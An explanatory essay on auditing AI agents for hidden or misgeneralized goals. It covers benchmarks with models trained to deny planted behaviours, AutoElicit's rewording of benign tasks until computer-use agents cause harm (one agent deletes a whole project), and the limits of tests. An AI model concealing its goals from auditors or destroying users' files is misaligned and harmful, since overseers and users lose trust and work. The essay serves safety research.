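Some tools also turned up useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues say this happened because the investigator used the tool too little, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. So a better tool for looking inside a model, such as the activation edits in the maze study, may not lead to better hypotheses.

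Petri's results depend heavily on its starting list of instructions. It turns short written instructions into long conversations with the target. The researchers used its 106 standard instructions, many of which concern opportunities for sabotage. With these transcripts, the investigator recognised a model that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. The researchers say the standard instructions cover a rather narrow set of scenarios.

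With ten guesses, an investigator can also be right by luck. One that never spoke to the target could list the same ten common faults every time, including flattery and self-promotion, and would be right about at least two of the 14 behaviours. In a real audit nobody knows the correct answer, so each of the ten guesses would need its own targeted test.

### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

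The largest difference in the audit came from how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded on 86.6 per cent of runs with document-trained models after the weaker training against confessing, and 82.6 per cent after the stronger. The overall average was 58.0 per cent, and there were equally many models of each kind. The average for models trained on example conversations must therefore have been only about

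$$\frac{4\times 58.0-86.6-82.6}{2}\approx 31 \text{ per cent}.$$

A document-trained model was trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour, so a good prompt can get it to describe that behaviour. An agent that picks up a proxy from its reward has no such descriptions in its training, and in this respect it is more like the models trained on examples, where the best tools helped little. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that simple techniques can recover the training text from some document-trained models, but those techniques wouldn't help with an agent that had no such text to recover.

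The planted behaviours also had to be easy to describe, because somebody wrote them down first. Goals that arise in ordinary training may be hard to describe. For example, nobody established exactly what the maze network's corner goal was. An investigator could find good evidence of such a goal but still have no short answer that a grader would mark as correct.

The investigator in the benchmark also knew there was something to find. In a real audit, finding nothing could mean that the model has no hidden goal or that the audit missed one. Success rates ranged from 31 to 85 per cent depending on the training, so it is hard to say how much a failed search should reassure anyone.

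However, some unplanned goals might be easier to find than the planted ones, because the researchers trained these models to deny their behaviour, and a model with an accidental proxy may have no tendency to hide it. The tests also used a fairly cheap investigator model, and a stronger one might do better with the same tools.

### Hypotheses written by a language model

A language model can read a task and propose what might go wrong, instead of questioning the agent. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoElicit, a system that does this for computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. AutoElicit starts with harmless tasks and looks for small changes in wording that lead the agent to do damage. The reworded request must still be one that an ordinary user might make, and it must not ask for or mention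 the harm.

The first stage produces hypotheses without trying them out:

1. A language model reads the task and a description of what is on the screen. It proposes a harm that could plausibly happen and a slightly changed instruction that makes it more likely.
2. Three other models score the proposal. They judge, for example, whether the harm is possible and severe and whether the instruction is realistic and harmless.
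3. The first model reads the scores and the reasons for them and writes better proposals. After several rounds, the system keeps those that pass.

This gave 361 proposals for 66 tasks. In the second stage, the agent carries out the changed instruction, and other models summarise what it did and look for harm. If they find no harm, a model rewrites the instruction based on what happened, and the agent tries again, for up to ten rounds. Each new wording has to pass the realism check before the agent tries it.

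In one case, the changed instruction asked the agent to clean up untracked files and build artefacts in a project and then upload the result. A file is untracked if the version-control program has no stored copy of it, which was true of every file in this project. The agent noticed this, deleted them all anyway and uploaded an empty update.

The next table shows how many proposals led to harm, according to the automatic evaluator, when GPT-5 rewrote the instructions.

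| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks using several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% of 109 | 60.8% of 194 |
| Operator | 81.6% of 136 | 67.8% of 171 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% of 60 | 86.7% of 60 |

These rates are somewhat too high. When people checked a sample of the reported harms, they confirmed 79.5 per cent. If the same share holds for all the reported harms, the first figure for Haiku falls from 72.5 to about 58 per cent. The evaluator seldom missed a harm, since people agreed with 98 per cent of the 50 "no harm" verdicts they checked.

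The baseline is a more serious difficulty. For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues ran each original task five times and kept only tasks that never led to harm. But suppose the original wording leads to harm in 20 per cent of runs. The task would still pass this check with probability $0.8^5\approx 0.33$. Over ten further runs, the agent would then cause harm at least once with probability

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89,$$

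even if nobody changed a word. Some of the successes may therefore come from repetition. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because AutoElicit did much better than two versions of an earlier method for changing instructions. Running each *original* instruction as often as the changed ones would show how much the wording contributes.

### Do the proposals go beyond the designers' list?

Jones and colleagues helped the model think of harms by giving it 28 templates, such as deleting a file, changing network settings or publishing private content. They also gave it four known weaknesses of such agents to exploit, including vague instructions and too much freedom to decide. The deleted project fits the first template on the list, "Delete File".

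The template already included the possibility that agents might delete files. The model supplied which files an agent might delete, in which task, and after what kind of request. These details are still a useful contribution, because the template can't serve as a test without them, and writing hundreds of specific cases by hand would take a long time.

The system can go beyond the templates in two ways. The evaluator doesn't require the harm that the first model proposed, so a run also counts if the agent does some other damage. After the runs, another program groups the successful instructions by what they have in common. From 437 successes with Haiku, it produced 99 categories, which it combined into 29 clusters. In one recurring pattern, vague requests to clean up led to overly broad deletions.

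Such a pattern is closer to a suspected proxy than anything in the templates. An investigator could name the proxy "remove everything untracked" and the intended goal "tidy up without losing work", and compare two projects. In the first, the only untracked files are build artefacts that the user can easily recreate, so both goals lead to the same deletions. In the second, the untracked files also include the user's only copy of some code. An agent that deletes the artefacts in both projects but spares the code is not following the proxy.

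This comparison would also help distinguish a proxy goal from a misunderstanding. To exclude simple mistakes, Jones and colleagues search the agent's written reasoning for deliberate steps towards the harm. That is weaker evidence than a pair of tasks, and Operator doesn't provide any written reasoning. An agent might delete the code because it wrongly believes that a copy exists. If it still deletes the code when the task states that there is no copy, a misunderstanding becomes a much less plausible explanation.

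AutoElicit would miss any proxy that does no serious damage. The first stage discards proposals that score below 65 out of 100 for severity, so the needless web searches by the agent trained with tagged questions would probably never reach the second. The system also changes only the instruction and leaves the files, windows and settings as they are, so an agent that has learned to rely on where a file usually is could pass every round. Jones and colleagues leave changing the environment to future work.

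## What a passed test rules out

Suppose an investigator moves the cheese, the walls and the starting square, and the mouse fetches the cheese every time. This is evidence against "go to the corner" and any other goal that would have sent the mouse elsewhere in those levels, but not against a goal that would have led to the same behavior in all of them. For example, if each test maze held one piece of cheese, the mouse's goal could still be "fetch the cheese unless there are two pieces".

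Anyone can invent more goals that a passed test doesn't rule out, but most are far-fetched. The important questions are how many plausible ones remain and whether better levels could rule them out.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers watch an agent and try to infer the reward it is maximising. Many reward functions usually fit the behaviour they observe. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for this.

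The first kind is called representational unidentifiability. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in their units and starting point. A reward that is the same everywhere also belongs here, since it makes every behaviour optimal, so no observation can contradict it.

The second is experimental unidentifiability, where two reward functions both fit what the agent has done so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can arise this way when the situations that separate two goals first appear after training.

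Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that takes a shortest path to a square $x$ from anywhere in a grid. The agent may value only $x$, or it may also value another square, $y$, a little and choose shortest paths that pass through $y$ where it can. When the walls are moved to make a new maze, where $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, the agent goes to $y$, which shows that it values $y$ too.

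To state this exactly, let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ be the same table for the agent's own choices. A list of rewards $R$, one per state, fits the policy $\pi$ if

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the discounted return from each state, so the condition means that the agent couldn't do better by switching to another action. Let $K(E,\pi)$ be the set of all rewards that satisfy it in environment $E$. After $n$ experiments, the candidates are those in

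$$K(E^1,\pi^1)\cap K(E^2,\pi^2)\cap\dots\cap K(E^n,\pi^n).$$

Each new environment can only shrink this set. If all remaining candidates predict the same behaviour there, it doesn't shrink at all.

### How many environments it takes

Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can connect the states in any way, including letting the agent jump between distant places. Their method needs surprisingly few environments:

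1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. The preferred states go on to the next round, until one is left. A similar contest finds the least rewarding state.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying for good and taking a gamble. The gamble leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the best one.
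3. Adjust $\alpha$ after each choice, halving the range of possible values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the state's reward is $1-\alpha$ at the point where the agent is indifferent.

One environment can hold all the comparisons in a round, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, each of the two contests takes about 7 rounds and the gambles take another 7, for a total of 21 environments.

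So infinitely many candidate goals don't require infinitely many tests. But the result assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, however strange. A trained network may make mistakes in an unfamiliar maze, and an investigator who read a mistake as a deliberate choice would rule out the network's real goal.

The result also assumes that the reward depends only on states the experimenter listed in advance. If the states are the squares of a maze, "reach the cheese wherever it is" isn't among the candidates, because its reward also depends on the cheese's position. Adding that position increases the number of states from 100 to 10,000, but the number of environments only from 21 to about 35. Including an extra feature therefore adds few environments, but the experimenter has to think of the feature first.

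Amin and Singh then limited the experimenter to building walls in a 10 by 10 grid. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best method they tried misjudged its worst square by more than 5 points on average. After 25 random mazes, the largest error was still 0.97, almost as bad as missing a 1-point square entirely. An algorithm that chose each maze to rule out as many remaining candidates as possible reduced the error to that level after 16 mazes and to 0.27 after 25.

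After a while, adding random mazes seemed to stop helping, perhaps because typical mazes provided no new information. This is good evidence for choosing levels deliberately, though the simulated agent always acted optimally and the experimenter could see its choice in every square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to identify the reward. It notes that identifying the reward remains a problem if a human and an agent merely act together in a single environment.

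### What no environment can settle

The units of a reward don't matter. The constant reward is a bigger problem, because an agent that is indifferent to everything might fetch the cheese in every test and then do something else later. Amin and Singh set this case aside because people usually study agents they believe have goals. A trained network could realistically pass in a similar way, through a collection of habits that happened to produce the right moves in the levels tested.

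An agent's mistakes also make its goal harder to infer. A mouse that ends up in the corner may be seeking the corner, or it may be seeking cheese and be bad at finding it. An investigator who allows for mistakes has to infer the goal and the skill together, and many combinations fit the same path. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest combination is not enough to identify the goal.

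### The investigators' list inside the formula

Could a calculation replace the investigators' judgement about which goals to consider? The definition of goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues uses a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, which applies Bayes' rule to an agent's behaviour. It compares two averages for a path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

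Here $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of a goal $R$, and $\eta(d)$ is the prior probability of a device $d$, a fixed rule for reacting to what lies ahead. If agents and devices have equal prior probability, the probability that an agent produced the path is $p_{\text{agt}}/(p_{\text{agt}}+p_{\text{dev}})$.

In their 20 by 20 grid, Langosco and colleagues used devices that respond only to the type of square in front of them (empty, wall, start or goal). They listed one goal for each accessible square ("reach this square") and one for the intended goal, wherever it was, and gave them all the same prior. To allow for mistakes, they let the agent make random moves at some rate and averaged over all possible rates.

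| Scripted path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its old place, path leads there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves until the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path. With natural logarithms, the gap of 15.1 in the first row means the path is more than three million times as probable under the agents as under the devices.

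The last column doesn't reveal which goal the agent has. For that, one compares two goals directly:

$$\frac{\eta(R_1\mid\tau)}{\eta(R_2\mid\tau)}=\frac{p(\tau\mid R_1)}{p(\tau\mid R_2)}\times\frac{\eta(R_1)}{\eta(R_2)}.$$

If both goals predict the same path, the first fraction on the right is 1, and observing that path doesn't change their relative probability. In the first row of the table, "reach this square" and "reach the intended goal" start out equally probable and remain so, however many such paths the investigator collects. A goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever path the agent takes. "Reach the intended goal unless the maze is large" was not on the list, so its prior was zero and no path could have made it more probable.

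For example, suppose an investigator gives "seek the cheese" a prior of 0.5, "seek the corner" 0.4, and "seek the cheese except in large mazes" 0.1. In a small maze with the cheese away from the corner, the mouse goes to the cheese. The two cheese goals predict this with certainty, while a corner-seeker does it by accident 2 per cent of the time. The probability of "seek the cheese" is now

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.4\times 0.02+0.1}\approx 0.82.$$

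Testing in more small mazes can never raise it above 0.83. If the investigator had left the third goal off the list and kept the other two in the same proportion, that omission alone would have raised the figure after the same success to 0.98, and repeated successes would have brought it arbitrarily close to 1.

### When training leaves two goals open

The lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is about the same ambiguity during training. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under all training conditions. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other conditions, every policy optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first.

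The lemma assumes that training may produce any agent that acts optimally for the intended goal in training. The proof is short:

1. Take an agent that acts optimally for the proxy goal under all conditions.
2. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in training is also optimal for the intended goal.
3. Training may therefore produce this agent.
4. Under the conditions where the goals diverge, it does very badly on the intended goal.

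The lemma depends almost entirely on the assumption that training is indifferent between such agents. The paper defines indifference relative to what the developers know, meaning that as far as they can tell, training could produce either agent. Real training algorithms do favour some solutions, so the lemma gives no probability of misgeneralization. If developers knew that their algorithm favoured the intended goal, the lemma would give them no reason for concern.

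Discarding agents that fail a test doesn't remove the problem. A team that trains agents, tests them and keeps those that pass is in effect running a longer training procedure that includes the test levels. The lemma applies again if some substantially divergent goal agrees with the intended one in those levels too. A good test makes this condition harder to meet. For example, when the cheese is moved away from the corner, the goal of reaching the corner no longer agrees with the goal of reaching the cheese.

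Sometimes investigators can't easily build the level they need. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of them accurate. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" therefore give the same answers throughout training, and differ only on errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. A second engineer could plant such an error to test which goal the agent learned. But this works only for errors that some person can devise, and the agent might have learned to predict the best-informed person involved. It would then pass the test too, because the second engineer knows about the error.

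### Ten features that can each change

Suppose a generator has ten features with two values each, 0 for the value in training and 1 for a changed value. Testing every combination would take at least $2^{10}=1{,}024$ levels.

Changing one feature at a time takes 11 levels, including the unchanged one. This finds any proxy that a single change exposes, but misses those that appear only when two features change together. For example, an agent that stops pursuing the intended goal only when the maze is large and the cheese is also far away would pass all 11. The maze-solving network's choices depended on more than one distance, which suggests that such goals could arise in practice.

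Fewer levels can do better. In a covering array of strength $t$, as Kokkala, Meagher, Naserasr and colleagues (2019) define it in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, every combination of values for any $t$ columns occurs in at least one row. With each column as a feature and each row as a level, six levels cover every pair of values:

| Level | Values of the ten features |
|---|---|
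| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 5 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 |
| 6 | 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 |

Each feature is changed (value 1) in three of the last five levels, and no two features have the same three. Any two sets of three out of five overlap, so every pair of features changes together in at least one level. Because the sets differ, each feature in the pair also changes in at least one level where the other doesn't. Both are unchanged in level 1.

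Testers want arrays with as few rows as possible because every row costs them a test, as *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) explains. Larger combinations are still affordable. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) discusses arrays with 12 rows that cover every triple of 11 two-valued features, and arrays with 24 rows that cover every set of four out of 12. Leaving out the surplus columns gives designs for ten features:

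| Design | Levels | Combinations it is sure to include |
|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 11 | Single changes only |
| Covering pairs | 6 | All values of any two features |
| Covering triples | 12 | All values of any three |
| Covering fours | 24 | All values of any four |
| Everything | 1,024 | All values of all ten |

With one more level than the one-at-a-time design, an investigator can cover every triple, but failures become harder to interpret. Each of levels 2 to 6 changes six features, so a failure there doesn't show which of them mattered, and the agent is more likely to fail from confusion. It makes sense to use the array to look for failures first, then change features one at a time to explain them.

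One run per level may also be too few. Of the 45 pairs of features, 15 change together in only one of the six levels. If the agent follows a proxy in that level but reaches the intended goal by accident half the time, a single run will miss the proxy half the time.

The larger limitation is the choice of columns, because an array covers only combinations of the features someone has listed. Real features also often have more than two values. In one of the mazes used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the cheese alone had 122 possible positions.

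### Three hundred levels without a failure

An investigator can draw levels at random instead of designing them. If the agent succeeds on 300 in a row, its failure rate is at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, since $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. This is the same calculation used earlier for a series of trained agents.

This limit doesn't require a list of goals, but it holds only for levels drawn in the same way as the test levels. Suppose the coin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being away from the wall in each test level, but is away from the wall in every level the agent meets later. The 300 test levels then have a 74 per cent chance of including no level with the coin away from the wall.

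If an investigator knows that no level will be more than $k$ times as common in later use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most $k$ times the rate in the test. If the rate in the test is at most 1 per cent, the limit is 5 per cent for $k=5$, but for $k=100$ it is 100 per cent and rules nothing out.

Accidental successes weaken the conclusion further. The standard CoinRun agent got a randomly placed coin about 59 per cent of the time without seeking it. If another agent ignores the coin only in some levels, and still gets it about 59 per cent of the time in those levels, a failure rate of 1 per cent means it ignores the coin in about 2.4 per cent of all levels.

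### Are learned proxies simple enough to list?

Training doesn't pick at random among the goals that fit. If learned proxies are usually simpler than the intended goal, as Langosco and colleagues expect, investigators could ignore contrived goals and test a short list of simple ones.

The earlier comparison of two goals shows why this would help. When two goals agree in every level tried, only their priors separate them, and a preference for simplicity supplies those priors. But many improbable goals can have a large combined probability. With ten features, there are 45 goals of the form "pursue the intended goal unless these two features have both changed". If each is a hundred times less probable than the intended goal, together they are still almost half as probable as the intended goal. Six levels are enough to test all 45, so simplicity is a better reason for stopping at pairs or triples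 of features than for testing only single ones.

There can also be many simple proxies. Langosco and colleagues compare training with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. Humans mostly pursue food, love and other things that used to correlate with having descendants. Each of these goals is simple, but someone who knew only what evolution selected for would have struggled to list them.

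A rule that is simple for a network may also not occur to a person. "Go to whatever shows up in the green channel" is an easy rule for a network that receives an image as three grids of numbers, one per color, but a person looking at the same image sees a yellow line. Following the opponent's paddle in Pong was another easy rule that looked odd to human players. So although simplicity is a strong argument against elaborate goals, it is a weak one against easy goals that people overlook.

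### Varying features that nobody suspects

Investigators can also vary every feature they have a setting for, without first deciding which ones matter. If ten two-valued features vary independently and at random, 300 levels will almost certainly include every combination of values for any four of them. In training, the same variation stops a feature from predicting the reward, so pursuing a proxy based on that feature no longer reliably earns reward, even if nobody has identified the proxy. In CoinRun, this worked even when only a small share of the coins were randomly placed.

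This seems to be the best answer to the incomplete list, but rare variation may not be enough. In the maze games, thousands of distinguishing levels failed to remove the proxy. For cases where every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other methods, such as having the agent ask an expert for help.

Some features can't vary freely because they define the goal. A generator can change the coin's position, size and colour, but it has to keep something that makes the object a coin. The agent may attach its goal to whatever stays fixed, and no amount of variation in the other features will show whether that is what the designers meant. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, the designers would have had to decide whether colour or shape defined the goal.

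### What a failed test shows

An incomplete list of possible goals matters much less when the agent fails. If an agent that can reach the coin repeatedly runs past it, it isn't reliably pursuing the coin. That conclusion holds even if the investigators never listed the agent's real goal or suspected the wrong proxy. In CoinRun, moving the coin exposed the failure before the test with the permeable wall showed that the agent was moving right rather than seeking the wall.

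The argument needs evidence that the agent had the skill to succeed, such as a high score on the proxy goal. After a failure, developers who know only that the agent misses the coin can train it on more coin positions, but they can't be sure this removes whatever goal it had learned.

Discarding the agents that fail a test may also make the remaining passes less reassuring. In the example with three goals, suppose that a team trains many agents, with each goal as common as its prior probability, and discards every agent that misses the cheese in a small maze. Agents that seek the cheese except in large mazes make up 10 per cent of the agents before the test and about 16 per cent of those that pass it. Their share rises because the test removes nearly all the corner-seekers but none of these agents, whose goal was missing from the list.
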